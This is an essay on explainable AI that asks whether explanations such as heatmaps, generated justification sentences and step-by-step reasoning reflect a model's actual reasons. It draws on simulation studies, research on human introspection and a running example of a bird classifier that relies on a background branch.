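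Whether an explanation highlights a sentence or a single word can also matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked a language model to predict how another model would answer a new question about a passage. Telling the predictor which sentence had most influenced the other model's previous answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, but telling it the most important word made almost no difference. Showing it the other model's step-by-step reasoning helped even more than identifying the sentence.

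### What a good score leaves out

In these results, feature-attribution heatmaps help people notice that a network relies on the background, but help less when the categories look alike. The results for catching errors favour explanations that connect with what people know about the subject, because that knowledge lets them recognise a bad reason. Pazzani and colleagues used labelled arrows that drew on such knowledge, but they used them to teach students about birds rather than about a network.

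The evidence that concepts help people predict a model is weaker because it comes mainly from the results with huskies and wolves. CRAFT also presented its concepts as unnamed groups of image crops, so its success supports showing people examples of a pattern as much as describing it in words. When Nguyen and colleagues showed people similar pictures, this helped with everyday objects but misled them about dogs. That fits the pragmatic view that an explanation's value depends on who is asking and what they already know.

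Counterfactual explanations have had less testing of this kind. Colin and colleagues mention one study, on artificial data, in which neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations helped people identify the features that biased a model.

Forward simulation has its own flaws. An explanation can raise the score by revealing the label, much as the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined revealed whether the model was right. Colin and colleagues prevented this by hiding explanations during the test. Even then, people can predict well while believing in the wrong rule, as Baer and colleagues found.

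As with the eye ring and the twigs, a wrong belief lowers the score only if the test includes cases where the belief and the truth lead to different answers. In Baer and colleagues' experiment the AI was always right, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was also correct about the curves. With a real network, an explanation can be correct about the network but wrong about the data. The experiment can't show whether people would notice when an explanation accurately reports a bad reason.

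## Must an explanation state the model's own reasons?

An explanation can support a prediction with a good reason that the model never used. Suppose a network labels a photograph "Bell's vireo" because of the mesquite branch behind the bird, and a second program adds, "This is a Bell's vireo because it has a broken eye ring." The eye ring is a good reason for the label, but the network didn't use it. An explanation that cited the branch would accurately report the network's reason, even though that reason is a bad one. How much it matters that an explanation gives the network's own reason depends on what people use the explanation for.

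### Uses that need the actual reasons

A developer who believes the sentence will look for faults in the wrong place. She might collect more photographs of eye rings while the network keeps mislabelling gray vireos that perch in mesquite. A loan applicant has a similar problem if the lender says he was rejected because of his income when the real reason was his address. He may earn more, apply again and be rejected again.

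Someone given a reason other than the model's own may also miss his chance to object. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, imagines a tool that treats a prisoner's Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for union picketing as signs of future crime. A prisoner who knew this could challenge the legality of a high-risk score, but if he were given a more respectable reason, he would not know he had grounds to do so.

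Doctors need a network's actual reasons to judge when it will fail. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, describes how radiologists find the L1 vertebra by scanning down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs and taking the one below it. Elton's own networks for finding L1 were brittle, and he suspects they did something cruder, such as looking for a bright object just above the kidneys. If so, an explanation that mentioned ribs would be anatomically correct but wrong about the network, and a doctor who believed it would not expect errors on a patient whose kidneys sit unusually low.

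### Uses for which good reasons may be enough

A student learning to identify birds needs facts about birds, so if the label is right, the sentence about the eye ring is equally useful whichever part of the photograph the network used. For this reason, Pazzani and colleagues recommended describing both of a bird's field marks, although each of their networks had apparently found only one.

Good reasons can also help a doctor check a diagnosis. If a program reports that a lung nodule has a spiky edge, the doctor can look at the scan and decide whether the edge is spiky and whether that suggests cancer. The doctor then has grounds for the diagnosis that do not depend on the model. But if a program gives a respectable-sounding reason for every label, users lose the warning that the model may have relied on something irrelevant. A birder who knew that the network had relied on a branch would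 look at the bird again, but the sentence about the eye ring will reassure her.

Scientists often want to explain the world rather than the model. Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that an attribution method's output can contribute to an explanation of the world when researchers interpret it using background knowledge, but is not usually such an explanation by itself. In their view, researchers should then test the resulting explanation as they would any other scientific explanation.

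The history of scurvy illustrates the value of explanation. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Sailors had boiled the juice or stored it in copper, which made it far less effective, and nobody understood these failures until chemists identified vitamin C. A feature attribution that gave lemons a high score would have been correct but would not have explained the failures.

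Whether a heatmap is faithful matters a good deal until an experiment confirms the hypothesis it suggested, but not afterward. Before the experiment, the main reason to take the hypothesis seriously is that an accurate model relied on the feature, and an unfaithful heatmap is not good evidence that it did. Even a faithful heatmap may highlight a suppressor, a feature that improves the model's predictions without itself being associated with the outcome.

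Boge and Mosig describe a case in which physicists established what a network had learned. The network separated particle signals from background events. Its performance hardly improved when it was given certain physical quantities as extra inputs, but was ruined when the information about those quantities was removed from the data. The network had evidently already been extracting that information from its original inputs. The physicists could recognise the information only because they already knew the relevant physics.

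### Short explanations that predict

Zerilli defends a position between these two. He thinks an explanation can leave out or idealise a network's computation as long as the explanation is brief and lets people predict the network's outputs much better than chance. He borrows the idea of the intentional stance from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, people can predict a chess program's moves fairly well by treating it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, without reading its code.

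Zerilli applies this to a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. We can say it "believed" snow indicated a wolf. Snow is not a property of wolves, so this short explanation is enough to reject the network's reason. He also cites a risk assessment tool that used 137 variables, although people could predict its scores from an offender's age and number of previous convictions.

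This position gives the sentence about the eye ring less support than it might seem to, because Zerilli requires the cited factors to have actually influenced the output, and he uses prediction to check that they did. The explanation about snow omits the arithmetic but cites the right feature. The sentence about the eye ring cites the wrong one, so predictions based on it would fail on photographs of the same birds without the branch.

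Another of Zerilli's examples is harder to accept. Suppose a risk model uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race, and an explanation cites race. Zerilli grants that the explanation is somewhat misleading but considers it valuable if it predicts the scores. It could alert an auditor to a racial disparity. But a prisoner who wanted to know what would have changed his score would get a wrong answer, because race is not one of the model's inputs.

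Zerilli also accepts that a faithful explanation can be impossible to judge without further knowledge. One system predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. This is probably because doctors treat such patients more aggressively, but someone who did not know this might conclude that asthma protects people.

### What people know about their own choices

People often give reasons that did not influence them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

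Another experiment compared people's reports of what had influenced their judgments with outsiders' guesses. Women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then rated the applicant and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. The reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects for ratings of her intelligence, but between −0.31 and 0.14 for ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed. Observers who had never seen the application guessed the effects about equally well, and their guesses closely matched the reports.

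Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups relied on common beliefs about what affects such judgements. They propose that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, a standard that is also useful for machines. Any birder could write the sentence about the eye ring from the photograph and the label, so its plausibility is not evidence about the network.

More recent experiments suggest that people sometimes meet this standard. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Their reports correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices, with averages of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for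 films. Participants were more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices. But the attributes were part of the task, so these studies did not test for an unnoticed influence like the position of the stockings.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 philosophy article, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, a shopper might correctly report comparing the fabrics without knowing why the last pair seemed best. This would be a good defence of the shopper's report, but it would not justify the sentence about the eye ring, because people read that sentence as a claim about what caused the label.

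### Whether machines face a double standard

People's own explanations are unreliable, so it may seem unfair to demand better ones from machines, as Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Loan officers and judges rely partly on hunches and first impressions that they cannot describe accurately. When they give reasons, a few sentences are normally enough, and nobody asks to examine their brains. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they think it should require everyday reasons like these, not an account of a system's inner workings.

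Young (2022) reports that psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest people ask more of machines because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but denies that AI should therefore be held to the same standard. The hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and familiar. Those of AI systems vary with their data and goals, and Hill worries that they could produce anything from new forms of discrimination to human extinction. A less dramatic example is the bird network whose similarity scores depended partly on how the photographs were compressed. A birder may misdescribe how she recognised a vireo, but she would not have relied on file compression. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*,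 also argue that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms.

A simpler reply is that nobody can make a judge decide the same case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision. Anyone with access to a network can run the equivalent test thousands of times, so it is reasonable to expect better evidence about the network than about the judge. This evidence need not describe every weight. The double-standard argument is therefore persuasive against demanding a complete account of the computation, but not against demanding that a short explanation name the features that mattered.

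### Sentences written to fit a label

Several kinds of system try to provide readable reasons that are also the model's own. In 2016, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues built a program that writes a sentence about a bird from the photograph and the predicted species. Training minimises

L_R − λ E[p(C | s)]

L_R is low when the program assigns high probability to the words in people's descriptions of the birds. The second term rewards a generated sentence s if another program can identify the species C from it alone. Training therefore favours sentences that sound natural and mention distinctive features, but neither term measures which features affected the classifier's label. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this and called the sentences justifications rather than introspective explanations.

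The program also sometimes mentioned features typical of a species but absent from the photograph. In 2018 the researchers added a check that the phrases match parts of the photograph. The check makes the sentences more accurate about the bird, but not about the classifier.

### A diagnosis and its explanation from one network

A single network can also output a decision and an explanation together. Elton discusses two networks that classify lung nodules as cancerous or not and also rate visual attributes such as roundness and spikiness. Their developers presented the ratings as an explanation of the diagnosis, since both outputs come from the same early layers. Elton objects that the developers gave no evidence that the two outputs were related.

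He suggests measuring the relation in the last layer that the two outputs share:

R(A_j) = Σ_i MI(L_i, D) × MI(L_i, A_j)

Here L_i is the activity of unit i in that layer, D is the diagnosis and A_j is the rating for attribute j. MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The score is high if the units that are informative about the diagnosis are also informative about the attribute.

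But a high score does not show that the diagnosis depends on the attribute. Suppose a bird network's shared layer has one unit for a broken eye ring and one for a mesquite branch. Each is active for half the photographs, and the two agree on 90% of them, so their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the label depends only on the branch, the score for the eye ring is 0.53 × 1 + 1 × 0.53, or about 1.06. If the label depends only on the eye ring, the score is 1 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.53, or about 1.28. The eye ring therefore scores nearly as high when the label does not depend on it as when the label depends on it alone.

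Elton also proposes training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If this model is less accurate than the original network, the network must be using something besides the attributes. The network may still work differently even if the two are equally accurate.

### Attributions in words

Another approach turns an attribution into a sentence. In their experiment on predicting a language model's answers about a passage, Hong and Roth compared such sentences with explanations that models wrote themselves. They did not test image classifiers. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the percentage of exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions, with ranges covering the three models they explained.

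| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words, in a fixed template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Reason the model gave after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

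The rewritten attributions were more fluent than the templates but much less useful than a template that quoted the whole sentence. Much of the value of step-by-step reasoning did not depend on which model wrote it. Showing the predictor Llama's reasoning improved its predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, while showing it those models' own reasoning improved them by about 20.3 points. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, only the difference of about two points is evidence that a model's own reasoning supplied something an outsider could not have.

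The advantage of step-by-step reasoning also depends on the task. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that required general knowledge. Reasons that models gave after answering helped language-model predictors about as much as step-by-step reasoning did. Explanations also helped people predict the answers, even though other research had questioned whether such explanations are faithful. Better predictions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation reports what produced the answer.

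### Beliefs and desires in a heatmap

People may infer something false from an explanation that contains no false statements. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that people fill the gaps in an explanation with what they know about human behaviour. They cite evidence that both AI experts and lay people do this, and that the effect is stronger when the explanation is in ordinary language.

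Their main example is a self-driving car that misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h because debris covers its camera, then hits a bump and crashes into a wall. People naturally say that the car believed the limit was 50 and wanted to drive at that speed. They treat the debris as a cause of that belief, and the bump as a cause of the crash that is independent of it. If an explanation omits one of these elements, people tend to supply their own.

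A heatmap omits most of the model's reasons. Jacovi and colleagues note that readers can take highlighting in a text to mark a definition, a summary or something the highlighter found unclear. A birder who sees a bright patch around a vireo's eye may likewise assume that the network noticed the gap in the ring and took it as a sign of the species, but the heatmap's scores show neither. Zerilli welcomes talk of a network's beliefs because it can be a convenient way to predict outputs, but the birder has inferred a specific belief from a patch of colour.

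Jacovi and colleagues judge an explanation by its coherence, meaning that the model's later behaviour does not contradict what people understood from the explanation. People can revise their understanding when they find a contradiction, but how soon they find one depends on which cases they see. The sentence about the eye ring could remain coherent for years if every Bell's vireo shown to the network is sitting in mesquite.

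### Testing the sentence about the eye ring

The sentence combines three claims that need different evidence:

1. This bird has a broken eye ring. Anyone can check this in the photograph.
2. A broken eye ring distinguishes Bell's vireos from gray vireos. Ornithologists can check this by examining birds.
3. The network gave this label because of the broken eye ring. Only evidence about the network can support this.

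Researchers can test the third claim by editing the eye ring and the branch separately. The table gives invented scores for "Bell's vireo" from two networks that agree on the original photograph.

| Photograph | Network that uses the eye ring | Network that uses the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Broken ring, branch present | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ring closed, branch present | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Broken ring, branch removed | 0.9 | 0.2 |
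| Ring closed, branch removed | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Any unfamiliar change might lower the score, so the edits have to look natural, and researchers should compare them with edits of the same size elsewhere in the picture. They should also edit several field marks together, in case the network can rely on other marks when the eye ring changes. They would need to repeat the test on many photographs to show that the network generally uses the gap to tell the two species apart. Opening a gap in a gray vireo's ring should raise the score for "Bell's vireo", just as closing the gap in a Bell's vireo's ring lowers it.

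Some background knowledge has no counterpart in the network to test. A birder might add that the eye ring is a better clue than the branch because birds inherit their markings and can change their perch. This is a reason to prefer a network that uses the ring, but editing a photograph could not show that the network's label depended on facts about inheritance. If the test shows that the network used the branch, an explanation can still include the birder's knowledge as long as it separates the two claims, as in "The network relied on the branch. A birder would identify this as a Bell's vireo by its broken eye ring."
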